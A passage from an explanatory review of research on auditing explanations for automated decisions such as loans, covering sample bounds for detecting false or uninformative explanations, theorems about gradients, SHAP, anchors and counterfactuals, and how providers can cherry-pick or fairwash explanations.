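| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

If each pair has a 4.25% chance of exposing the model, the chance that 107 pairs all fail is 0.9575 to the power 107, or just under 1%. Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence requires 160 to 2,555 pairs, but those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes about a third fewer pairs. The shares of pairs that expose a model are also averages, and they varied widely from one network to another. Setting one forbidden input to a random value worked better, exposing the model 8.09% of the time, but it can produce odd profiles that a provider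 might recognise as tests.

An applicant on her own is unlikely to send 107 fake applications, and Le Merrer and Trédan point out that a provider could limit queries or ban people who make too many. A consumer organisation could probably send that many to a website that gives instant quotes. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study the company's surge pricing.

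Severe discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a bank accepts a share P of applicants from one group and only α times that share from another, and that it would also accept anyone it accepts from the disfavoured group if they belonged to the favoured one. The chance that a test pair exposes the bank is then

P × (1 − α)

If the bank accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other, each pair has a 10% chance of exposing a false explanation, and 44 pairs give 99% confidence of detecting it. If it accepts 50% and 5%, eight pairs are enough. A provider is most likely to avoid detection if it uses a forbidden input only to decide a few close cases.

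### Explanations too narrow to contradict

An outsider could expose a model by finding an incoherent pair in its decisions, even if the provider explained nothing. A provider that states a rule makes the search easier. If the toy bank says it refuses everyone with an income below 2, anyone who got a loan with a lower income contradicts that rule, whatever their age or job. Customers who compare letters are much more likely to find such a person than two people who match in every legitimate input.

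The bank can protect itself by narrowing its rules. It could say that it refuses everyone with an income below 2 who is aged 34 to 36, rents a flat and has changed jobs twice. Few other customers fit that description, so few could contradict the bank.

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure the consistency of a set of explanations by how often people with the same explanation also got the same decision. Their extreme case compares two providers in an infinite population. The first gives each person a different reason, so its explanations are perfectly consistent, but only because no two people share one. The second gives each reason to exactly two people, one accepted and one refused, so its consistency is only 0.5. An auditor's finite sample, however large, will almost certainly not include both members of any pair,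 so the two providers' explanations will look the same.

Auditing becomes possible when explanations repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations the provider uses. They illustrate this with decision trees trained on the Adult dataset, which records 14 facts about each of 48,842 people and whether they earned more than $50,000. Each tree served as both the model and the explanation, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 possible explanations, the auditor needed 4,300 cases before the estimate reached 0.9.

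This method needs people who received identical explanations. Many providers would never issue the same one twice, because the explanation contains exact numbers.

### What an auditor of local explanations measures

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, avoid this problem by asking whether an explanation also holds for people whose cases are similar to the recipient's, even if those people received different explanations. They treat a local explanation as a region R around the person's case, paired with a simple rule g that is supposed to give the same decisions as the model f inside R. In "we refuse everyone with postcode 0 and an income below 2", R covers everyone with postcode 0 and an income below 2, and g is to refuse.

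Anchors produces explanations of this kind when the inputs are numbers. Each region is a box, defined by a range for each input, and the rule gives one decision for the whole box. Methods that use a model's gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes, fit less neatly because they give a linear rule without stating its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg take the region to be a small ball around the case, and they treat LIME similarly.

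The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. Suppose the toy bank tells an applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 2, and 1,000 people have such incomes. If 300 of them got a loan because of their postcodes, the local loss is 0.3.

To judge the provider as a whole, the auditor chooses a threshold γ, say 0.1, and counts an explanation as bad if its local loss is at least γ. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations are bad. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average of the local losses, because the average can be the same whether a provider misleads a few people badly or is slightly wrong with everybody.

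The size of the regions matters most. A region's local mass is the share of the population that falls inside it, and the locality of a set of explanations, written λ, is the smallest local mass among their regions. If the narrowest rule applies to one person in a thousand, λ is 0.001.

In their proofs, the auditor receives n cases drawn at random from the population, with the decision and explanation for each, and has to estimate the explainability loss. The auditor can't choose the cases or run new ones through the model.

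### How many cases the auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that small regions can make this task impossible in practice. For any auditing method, and almost any population in which at least one input varies continuously, there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ that defeat the method when

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the error tolerances for the threshold and the final estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The method counts as defeated if its estimate is wrong by more than the tolerances at least a third of the time. When ε is small, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times as many cases.

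An auditor can test an explanation only on cases in its region, meaning the cases its rule applies to. If a rule applies to one person in a million, 10,000 random cases will probably include nobody else it applies to. One case per region is not enough either. Suppose an explanation counts as bad when it is wrong for at least 25% of its region. One bank's explanations are each wrong for 20% of their regions, so none of them is bad. At a second bank, 80% of explanations are right for their whole region and 20% are wrong for their whole region, so 20% are bad. An auditor with one case from each region would find that 20% of cases contradict the rule at either bank. The auditor would need several cases from the same region to notice that the second bank's errors are clustered.

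The proof uses a subtler version of this trick. It constructs two providers whose error rates vary from region to region in ways the auditor can't tell apart without many cases from the same region. With both tolerances at 0.01, the auditor needs at least 24 cases from one region to learn anything about which provider it faces.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a result in the auditor's favour. An auditor can split its cases into two sets and use one set to test the explanations in the other. For each explanation it tests, it finds the cases that fall in the region and counts how many the rule gets wrong. Up to logarithmic factors, this works once the number of cases reaches

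1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimate. The dependence on λ is again roughly 1/λ, so the size of the regions really does determine how hard the audit is. Suppose every region holds at least a tenth of the population, the threshold is 20% give or take five percentage points, and the auditor wants the share of bad explanations to within ten points with 95% confidence. With the constants from the proof, about 400,000 cases are guaranteed to be enough. If the smallest region holds a hundredth of the population, the number rises to about 3.7 million. A large bank's regulator could collect that many, and since the guarantee covers every possible model, fewer may do in practice.

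### Why regions can become so small

Even an honest provider may have to issue narrow explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which every reasonably accurate explanation has to be narrow. The population lies on three nested spheres, with a third of the people on each. The model accepts everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation must consist of a ball-shaped region and a linear rule, which divides the region with a flat boundary.

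They prove that for anyone on the outer sphere, when there are d inputs and d is at least 5, one of two things must be true:

- the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region, or
- the region contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the population.

The spheres are so close together that almost every person on the middle sphere has a near-twin on the outer one who got the opposite decision. A linear rule is right about both twins only if its flat boundary passes between them. Because the spheres curve, the boundary can do this only in a thin band, and elsewhere it gets one twin in each pair wrong. A small enough region avoids the problem because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat. But in high dimensions such a patch contains a tiny share of the sphere. With 5 inputs it contains at most 1 person in 81, and with 20 inputs less than one in a billion.

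If explanations with regions of this size were as hard to audit as the lower bound allows, the numbers would be enormous. The most cautious version of the constant in the proof puts the lower bound at

n = 1 / (2592 × λ^(1 − 8ε))

With a tolerance of 0.01 and λ = 3^(1−d), about 84,000 cases can be too few when there are 20 inputs, and about 10^18 can be too few when there are 50. The second figure is over a hundred million times the number of people alive.

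This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines theorems about different kinds of explanation. The lower bound applies to boxes in which the rule is a single decision, while the sphere example uses balls with linear rules. The spheres are also contrived. With 20 inputs, the gap between the middle and outer spheres is less than a millionth of their radius, and the gap between the inner and middle spheres is far smaller. No one has shown that loan applicants are arranged like this.

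Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg nevertheless expect real explanations of images to have tiny regions. Gradient methods and LIME highlight the pixels that mattered in one photograph, and a linear rule based on those pixels would tell you little about almost any other photograph. Anchors pastes parts of the original image onto other pictures, so its regions consist mostly of composites that nobody would take with a camera. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg base these arguments on how the methods work and didn't measure the regions.

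### Measuring a provider and catching one

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex settings with many inputs, people can't verify explanations unless they already trust the provider. They add that groups of users, such as those a charity might organise, can never audit explanations. Their proof shows only that, whatever method an auditor uses, there is some provider the auditor will misjudge if the regions are small and the cases too few. Other providers with equally small regions may be easier to assess.

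The theorem is about measuring how often a provider misleads people, and an auditor might need far less data to catch the provider misleading someone. With tolerances of 0.01, about 50% of one provider's explanations in the proof are bad, and about 54% of the other's. The auditor can't tell which provider is which, but it can see that both give many bad explanations. Many recipients could see this for themselves, because the construction gives everyone, including people the model refused, a rule that predicts acceptance.

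A competent liar would at least send each person a rule that fits their own decision, as in the bouncer problem. An auditor can then disprove the rule only by finding somebody else in its region whose decision contradicts it. If the population divides into equal regions of the size in the 20-input example, the auditor needs about 40,000 random cases for an even chance that any two share a region. With 84,000 cases, about three pairs would share one. That would probably be enough to catch a bank whose rules were wrong for half the people in every region, though the auditor still couldn't say how many of its letters were false. With 50 inputs, the auditor would need about 600 billion cases for the same even chance. No group of customers could collect that many, so this kind of audit wouldn't catch even a bank that lied to everybody.

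### Where outsiders do better

Real regions can be much larger than those in the spheres example. When Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on the Adult data, one rule for a 38-year-old farm worker covered 7,438 people, nearly half the test data, and the model gave 95% of them the same decision. A stricter rule for the same man covered 1,690 people, 98% of whom got the same decision. With 14 inputs, the limit in the spheres example would be about one person in 1.6 million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit Anchors on tables with few inputs, the kind of data many lenders use.

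The stricter rule was more accurate, but an auditor had less than a quarter as many people to check it against. A provider that makes its explanations more accurate by narrowing them also makes them harder to verify, intentionally or not.

An auditor who could choose which cases to put to the model would avoid most of the difficulty. Dasgupta and colleagues note that the number of cases needed from inside a region depends only on the precision required. About 740 are enough to estimate a local loss to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region. The auditor would still have to find or invent realistic people who fall inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is a third party with more access to the model, and there are several proposals for arranging this.

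The auditing theorems don't cover SHAP, because it specifies neither a region nor a simple rule. Dasgupta and colleagues can test it for consistency, but only after rounding its numbers so that some explanations repeat. On the Adult data, they estimated its consistency at 0.02 with the exact values and 0.95 with values rounded to one decimal place. SHAP's true consistency is perfect, because two people whose contributions have the same total must have the same score. But this test wouldn't catch false contributions that have the right total, like the toy bank's −5 and 0.

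Knowing what kind of model a provider uses can also help outsiders detect a false explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that claim to choose the best counterfactual by a stated standard, such as the fewest changes, but choose one that suits them. It proves that no auditor can detect this if the provider could be using any model and any method, because some combination of the two would have produced the same explanation without cherry-picking.

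They also prove that a limit on the type of model can expose a false report. Suppose a bank says that it adds up points for income and for gender and lends above a cut-off. Its letters reveal four decisions:

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Refused | Accepted |
| Men | Accepted | Refused |

No points system could produce these four decisions. The accepted pair includes one low income, one high income, one woman and one man, and so does the refused pair, so both pairs must have the same total score. But each accepted applicant scored above the cut-off and each refused applicant below it, so the accepted pair must have the higher total. Four letters are therefore enough to prove that the bank has misdescribed its model. A bank that said only that it used a large neural network could not be caught this way, because a network could easily produce the same decisions.

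Broad explanations help for a similar reason. Some providers explain a black box with one simple model meant to imitate it for everybody, so the region is the whole population and every case the auditor collects is relevant. *Washing the Unwashable* (2022), by Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, introduces a test for such explanations called FRAUD-Detect, which compares how often the simple model agrees with the real one in each group. A simple model that hides discrimination has to disagree with the real one about the people who suffer it. In their experiments, the gaps between groups were significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed models than for honest ones, and the test remained effective against an adversary who knew how it worked. Hinns and colleagues caution that an honest imitation will also fit some groups better than others, so a gap is evidence of fairwashing but doesn't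 prove it.

### Passing an audit

Explanations can pass an audit because the auditor checked too few of them. In an example that Hinns and colleagues ran on the Adult data, a provider generated ten counterfactuals for each person and claimed to report the one that changed the fewest inputs, but it avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and all ten candidates. It found nothing wrong among the first 10 people, because several counterfactuals often tied for the fewest changes and the provider could choose an innocuous one. Among the first 100, it found 8 who should have received a different explanation. When the provider instead claimed to report the counterfactual closest to the person's real data, ties were less of a problem, and checking the first 10 people was enough to expose the false claim.

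A provider that looks at the candidate explanations before announcing its standard is harder to catch. It can pick the explanation it likes and then name a reasonable standard that ranks it first. Even an auditor who reruns the code and gets identical results can't rule out that the provider tried other standards or settings without disclosing them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. A low explainability loss shows that the rules match the model's decisions in the regions the provider chose. The bank could shrink each region until it contained only the recipient. Every rule would then be perfectly accurate but would tell her nothing beyond the decision she already had.

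## Proofs about how much a truthful explanation reveals

A bank can send an applicant an honest, correctly computed explanation from which she learns nothing about how it would treat her next year or how it treats anyone else. Günther and colleagues prove when this happens. Their results hold even if the provider has the best intentions and calculates its explanations exactly, so in these cases she would learn no more from a clearer letter.

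### What an explanation rules out

The proofs compare three collections of models. F contains every model that the applicant thinks the bank might be using, so it represents her background knowledge. She might know, for example, that the bank uses a decision tree. When she learns her score, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one. This leaves

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

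where f is the bank's real model and x₀ is her application. When she reads the explanation, she can also discard every model for which that explanation would have been wrong. The models that remain are F_explain.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which means the explanation lets her discard at least one more model. This is a very weak requirement. A decision tree's output changes only at its cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the bank tells her that the gradient is zero at her application, she can discard the trees that have a cut-off at exactly her income. But each discarded tree has a near-copy whose cut-off is a fraction of a penny lower, and which gives the same decision to everyone she is ever likely to hear about.

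Günther and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition. Pick n people at random and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if there is some chance that reading it shortens this list. In symbols, for a random sample S,

P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

where F|S is the list of possible combinations for the people in S. A method is fully uninformative for F if its explanations almost never shorten the list, however large the sample.

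A faithful explanation can still be uninformative. If the bank explained a score by repeating it, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but useless. An applicant may also already know what the explanation would reveal. If she knows that each unit of every input adds exactly one point, she learns nothing from being told the gradient.

### One gradient, two models

With income 1 and postcode 0, the toy bank's applicant scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2, short of the 4 she needs. Suppose she knows that the formula is linear,

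score = a × income + b × postcode + c

but doesn't know the three numbers. From her own score she learns only that a + c = 2, so she can't tell whether a higher income would help. The gradient gives her the two slopes, a = 2 and b = 3. It follows that c = 0, and only one model is left. She can now work out that she would score 4 with an income of 2, and that someone with her income and a postcode of 1 scores 5.

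Now suppose she knows only that the score is almost linear. Günther and colleagues consider smooth functions that stay within some tiny distance ε of a straight line or plane. Wiggles of that size would hardly affect anyone's score. But the bank might then be using this model:

score = 3 − income + 3 × postcode + 0.001 × sin(3000 × (income − 1))

This also gives her a score of 2. The last term never changes a score by more than 0.001, but it is so steep at her income that it adds 3 to the slope, making it −1 + 3 = 2. The gradient is therefore still 2 for income and 3 for postcode. With an income of 2, however, she would now score about 1 and be refused. If one unit of income is £20,000, the first £8 of a pay rise would raise her score and the rest would lower it, apart from small ripples.

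The general proof uses the same trick, starting with any model g that fits her score and any finite sample of other people. If the inputs vary continuously, nobody in the sample will have exactly her inputs, so a small enough ball around her application contains none of them. The proof replaces g with the bank's real model f inside the ball and joins the two smoothly at the edge. The patched model has the right gradient at her application and still gives everyone in the sample the score that g gave them. Since f and g give her the same score and both are continuous, a small enough patch also stays within ε of the line. Every combination of scores that was possible before she read the explanation is therefore still possible afterwards.

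A cap on the steepness of the model doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change abruptly. The applicant needs a limit on how quickly the slope changes. If it changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving a distance t in a direction with slope s changes the score by

s × t, give or take β × t² / 2

With s = 2 and β = 1, she would know that an income of 2 gives her a score between 3.5 and 4.5. The wavy model's slope changes by up to 9,000 per unit, so the same calculation would give her a margin of 4,500 points either way.

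### Results for the main methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a cap on its slope | That the slope is capped and changes no faster than a known rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | That the model is a tree of at most a known depth |
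| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | That the model is a tree of at most a known depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | None of the classes studied | Only that the model is a decision tree |
| Counterfactual that is some case with the opposite decision | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | That the tree has at most a known depth, or that the slope has a known cap and the bank reports the counterfactual's score |
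| Counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest such case | None of the classes studied | Only that the model is a decision tree or a continuous function |

Although SHAP averages over a whole population, it is not immune to a trick that alters the model near one person. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If inputs vary continuously, a random sample contains no such cases. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in the sample in a tiny box with any score, then adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average.

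The result holds even when the model adds up a separate function of each input. SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly for such models, so the applicant learns what her own income contributed but nothing about what a different income would contribute.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty, because SHAP also uses the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that nobody has. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with models that are constant on each cell of a grid. SHAP is informative if people are spread over all the cells, but it is uninformative if the two inputs are always equal, so that everyone is on the diagonal, and the applicant already knows the average score. Two models can then give every real person the same score and still produce different SHAP values.

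An anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions among 5% of the people it covers. In the proof, those exceptions can fall anywhere in the anchor's region, so any finite group of people there could all be exceptions. An anchor with 100% precision has no exceptions, so anyone who reads it knows the decision for everybody in its region.

The counterfactual "with an income of 2 you would have got the loan" describes a single case. If the bank could guarantee that this was the nearest case with the opposite decision, the applicant would also know that any case closer to hers would be refused. Günther and colleagues point out that the programs used in practice search by rules of thumb and can't give this guarantee.

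A limit on how fast the score can change also lets an applicant extend a counterfactual to other people. Suppose the bank tells her that she would have scored 5 with an income of 2.5, and she knows that the score changes by at most 4 points per unit of distance. Since 5 is one point above the cut-off, everyone within a quarter of a unit of that case would get the loan.

The results showing that explanations are uninformative still hold for any finite number of collected explanations, although for anchors the proof requires rules that don't overlap.

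These theorems also limit an auditor's ability to expose false explanations. Suppose the bank invents a gradient, and an auditor who knows only that the model is differentiable collects other people's scores. By the theorem, some differentiable model has the invented gradient and gives all of these people their actual scores, so the auditor can't use the scores to prove that the bank lied.

### How strict the definition is

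"Uninformative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the definition rules out a model only when the explanation makes that model impossible. If an anchor has 95% precision, the chance that ten random people it covers all got the opposite decision is about one in ten trillion. The definition still counts that outcome as possible, but an applicant would be right to ignore it. SHAP also lets an applicant who knows her own score calculate the average score.

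Günther and colleagues hope to extend the framework to conclusions that are very probable but not certain. For now, the result for anchors understates their usefulness. The result for gradients is harder to dismiss, because a gradient describes a single point and includes no estimate of how many other people it applies to.

The results on uninformative explanations also assume that inputs vary continuously, but a loan file might record age in whole years. If there are finitely many possible applicants, each with some chance of appearing, a large enough sample can include all of them, and then every non-trivial explanation counts as informative. This makes little practical difference, because twenty inputs with ten possible values each allow 10²⁰ different applicants, far too many for a real sample to include.

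The definition is also lenient because it accepts any reduction in the possibilities, however small. A decision tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 end points, and a counterfactual uses one of them. In the proof, an applicant who knows only her own decision cannot rule out a tree that gives alternating decisions to 1,023 other people. After she reads the counterfactual, the limit falls to 1,022. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they leave open how much information someone needs in practice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision, and calculate the best result any user could achieve with it.

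### Are real models simpler?

A more practical objection is that no bank would use a score with 3,000 ripples in it. Someone who thinks smooth models are much more likely than wavy ones can reasonably learn something from a gradient, even if it doesn't rule out the wavy ones. But smoothness isn't a safe assumption, because random forests are popular for this kind of data and their decisions can switch back and forth over short distances.

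*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) tests how far attributions reveal the behaviour of models trained on real data, and proves a theorem about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the contribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline case.

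Suppose a user of such a method wants to know whether a score rises or falls with income. In the worst case, whatever rule she uses to read the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising one kind of behaviour, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the other. Someone using the attribution to tell the two apart could do as well by tossing a coin. The proof works in nearly the opposite way to the one for gradients. It leaves the model unchanged near the applicant and alters it further away to give the attribution any desired value. Income can therefore have a positive SHAP value even though earning more would lower the applicant's score. The theorem applies to any class of models that includes functions made of straight pieces, which covers most neural networks.

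The problem also occurs outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered a family of very simple curves, a × xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At the point they studied, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

For their experiments, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test cases and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attribution showed which direction raised the output, and whether it identified which inputs the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables but failed in many other cases. On images, every method was close to guessing.

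Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were often quite simple, which would explain why gradients sometimes worked. If so, the objection that real models are smoother is right about some models. But Bilodeau and colleagues add that predicting whether a method will work requires detailed knowledge of the model and data, which a loan applicant doesn't have.

Someone who can run the model can do better by changing the input and seeing what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes when the output can't change faster than the input. If a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%, five random queries give a 92% chance of detecting the effect. When ten inputs are varied together, it takes about 20,000 queries to pass 90%. The calculation depends on knowing a limit on how fast the model's output can change with its input.

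*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. It also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate over a chosen range. A recipient can use such an explanation safely only if she knows the range.

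Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tables of data and leave text and language models to later research. Work on images fits the same pattern, in that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while people can often make sense of the gradients of classifiers trained to resist small changes in the input. These theorems don't cover language models' explanations of themselves, so experiments are needed to find out what those explanations reveal.

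### Where the background knowledge comes from

The toy bank's formula is about as simple as a model can be, but an applicant who knows only that a computer scored her would learn no more from its gradient than from the wavy model's. Similarly, every decision tree has a finite depth, but the SHAP theorem helps her only if she knows the depth limit.

The explanation doesn't supply this knowledge, but she might get it from a published formula or a regulator who has inspected the model. If her only source is the bank, she has to trust what the bank says about its model before she can learn anything from the explanation.

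A provider could add the missing information. Günther and colleagues prove that if the bank also states a distance within which the gradient is stable and a limit on how fast it changes there, the gradient becomes informative even to an applicant who knows only that the slope is continuous and capped. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) develop this into an explanation card, a document for ordinary recipients that accompanies the explanation and states which conclusions they can and can't draw from it.

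In their example, a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account is refused a loan. The bank says she would need $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she reaches $14,000 at 34. By then her age and income will both have changed, and the bank's counterfactual didn't cover either change. She is assuming that it will still hold after those changes, and that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt her application. With a random forest, either assumption could be false.

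Günther and colleagues wrote an explanation card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, addressed to an applicant with no savings. The card's advice is to save 100 marks, which is guaranteed to work as long as she has more than that and doesn't open a current account. According to the card, her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region of stability like this, within which the decision stays the same, and uninformative if there is no such region around either it or the applicant's own case. The region might be tiny, but the card would show that.

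Cards for SHAP are harder to write. A doctor who sees that SHAP values for age are higher among older patients may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for her patient if he were older. In one example, the predicted risk falls as the patient's age increases, because changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other features. The card therefore plots how much the prediction changes with age for each patient in a group of similar patients. If the changes differ too much, the doctor can see that the SHAP plot isn't a guide to what the model would predict.

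The bank writes the card, so an applicant who can't check the explanation can't check the card either. But the card's claim must hold for everyone in a stated region, like that of an anchor with 100% precision, so an auditor can test it against decisions about other applicants.

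## Demonstrations that providers can choose or manipulate explanations

A provider can shape an explanation without saying anything false, by choosing how to compute it or which of several true statements to send. It can also set out to deceive. Researchers have demonstrated both on public datasets, but none examined letters that a real company had sent. Their experiments therefore show how easily providers could do these things, but not how often they do.

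### Methods that disagree about one person

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000, with 87% accuracy. They explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP, and scores derived from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first.

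Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, found a similar disagreement over a patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic. The patient's body mass index counted towards the diagnosis under LIME but against it under SHAP. Plain gradients gave the most weight to a family history score, while SHAP gave the most to blood glucose. A hospital could tell this patient either that body mass index had counted towards the diagnosis or that it had counted against it, and either statement would correctly report the result of a standard method.

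The methods measure different things, so an auditor can't single out one explanation as the right one, although Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are often partly alike. One review they cite covers 25 methods, and each has its own settings, such as how many variants LIME generates, so the provider has many explanations to choose from.

### Models that agree but work differently

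A provider can also change its explanations by changing the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest to predict whether a patient's diabetes would progress further than the median within a year. The models were about equally accurate, at 71% and 74%, and agreed on 94% of predictions. Yet even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two models' predictions.

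Counterfactual explanations also varied between models. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that held for a typical customer under one model also held under another, although the two models were almost equally accurate. On breast tumour data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement, while a random forest had none.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because two models can reach the same decision by different routes, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Rawal and colleagues include this among their requirements for a good measure of explanations. The provider can still pick whichever accurate model has the more convenient explanations, but those explanations may be true of the model it uses.

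Bordt and colleagues trained two classifiers on the tumour data, one with the real diagnoses and one with random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. This matters more for trust than the previous result, because someone who saw only the explanations would have had little idea which classifier had learned anything.

### Choosing the comparison group

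The loan applicant's score is 2 × income + 3 × postcode, with income 1 and postcode 0. Comparing her with a richer population makes her income look more important than her postcode. The bank can also hide the postcode altogether by comparing her only with people from her own postcode, who have the same average income as everybody else.

| Reference group | Average income | Average postcode | Average score | Income's contribution | Postcode's contribution |
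|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 1 | 7 | −2 | −3 |
| Applicants from her postcode | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Postcode's contribution falls from −3 to 0, because she and her neighbours share a postcode. The bank can now truthfully write that her income accounts for the whole gap between her score and the average for her area, and comparing people with their neighbours sounds reasonable. But if the bank did this for everyone, postcode's contribution would be zero in every letter, even though moving up by one postcode raises a score more than an extra unit of income does. If the bank disclosed the area averages, an auditor could find a clue to postcode's effect, because areas with the same average income would have different average scores.

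Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with simulated data on two groups of people. When they changed the reference population from one group to everyone, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other. They point out that fields such as lending have no clear criteria for choosing the reference data. A doctor might compare a patient with others of the same age because age is already known to matter, but a bank could make the same kind of choice to hide a factor's influence.

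### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Counterfactuals give providers even more choice. Using a common type of black-box model on the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. A bank could use this variety to find advice that a particular customer can follow, or to hide the real problem by choosing a counterfactual that doesn't mention it.

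In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) list several motives for exploiting such disagreements, including avoiding blame and keeping out unwanted applicants. They add that a bank that hides unfair reasons in this way also denies rejected applicants the chance to contest the decision.

Hinns and colleagues formally defined this kind of selection in January 2026. A provider has a set of models, a set of methods for generating counterfactuals, and a rule for ranking the results. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the provider could have generated one that ranks higher.

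In one illustration, a lender called Bob says that he prefers explanations that change the fewest facts about the applicant. He refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and receives the loan. Bob didn't tell her that she would also have been accepted the first time if she had been a man. That explanation needs one change instead of two, so by his own rule he should have given it to her.

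The definition depends heavily on the rule. If Bob had said that he reports only changes an applicant can make, Alice's letter would have followed his rule but hidden the discrimination just as well. Many people would find that rule considerate, since telling Alice to become a man would not help her.

Bob could also choose his rule after seeing the candidates. Hinns and colleagues work through a case in which a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Two of her counterfactuals are:

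| What would have got her the loan | Number of changes | Overall distance from her real data |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first changes the fewest inputs of all the candidates, and the second is the closest once the inputs are on a common scale. Number of changes and scaled distance are both standard ways of ranking counterfactuals, so a provider that doesn't want to mention sex can say that it always reports the closest one.

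### Selection that looks like chance

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access that an auditor might have:

- With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods and ranking rule, along with the code and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.
- With partial access, some of this is missing. The provider might share its code but not its seeds, or let the auditor query the model without seeing it.
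- With explanation-only access, the auditor has nothing but the explanations, as when recipients or journalists pool their letters.

Without full access, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look like they came from an honest search, and honest searches vary widely.

Hinns and colleagues measured this variation with the simplest version of DiCE. This version replaces one of a person's characteristics at random with a value from someone else's record, then tries two at a time, then three, and stops when the decision changes. They compared a search that could alter any characteristic with one that could not alter sensitive ones, as a provider hiding discrimination might do. They repeated both searches with 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people each time.

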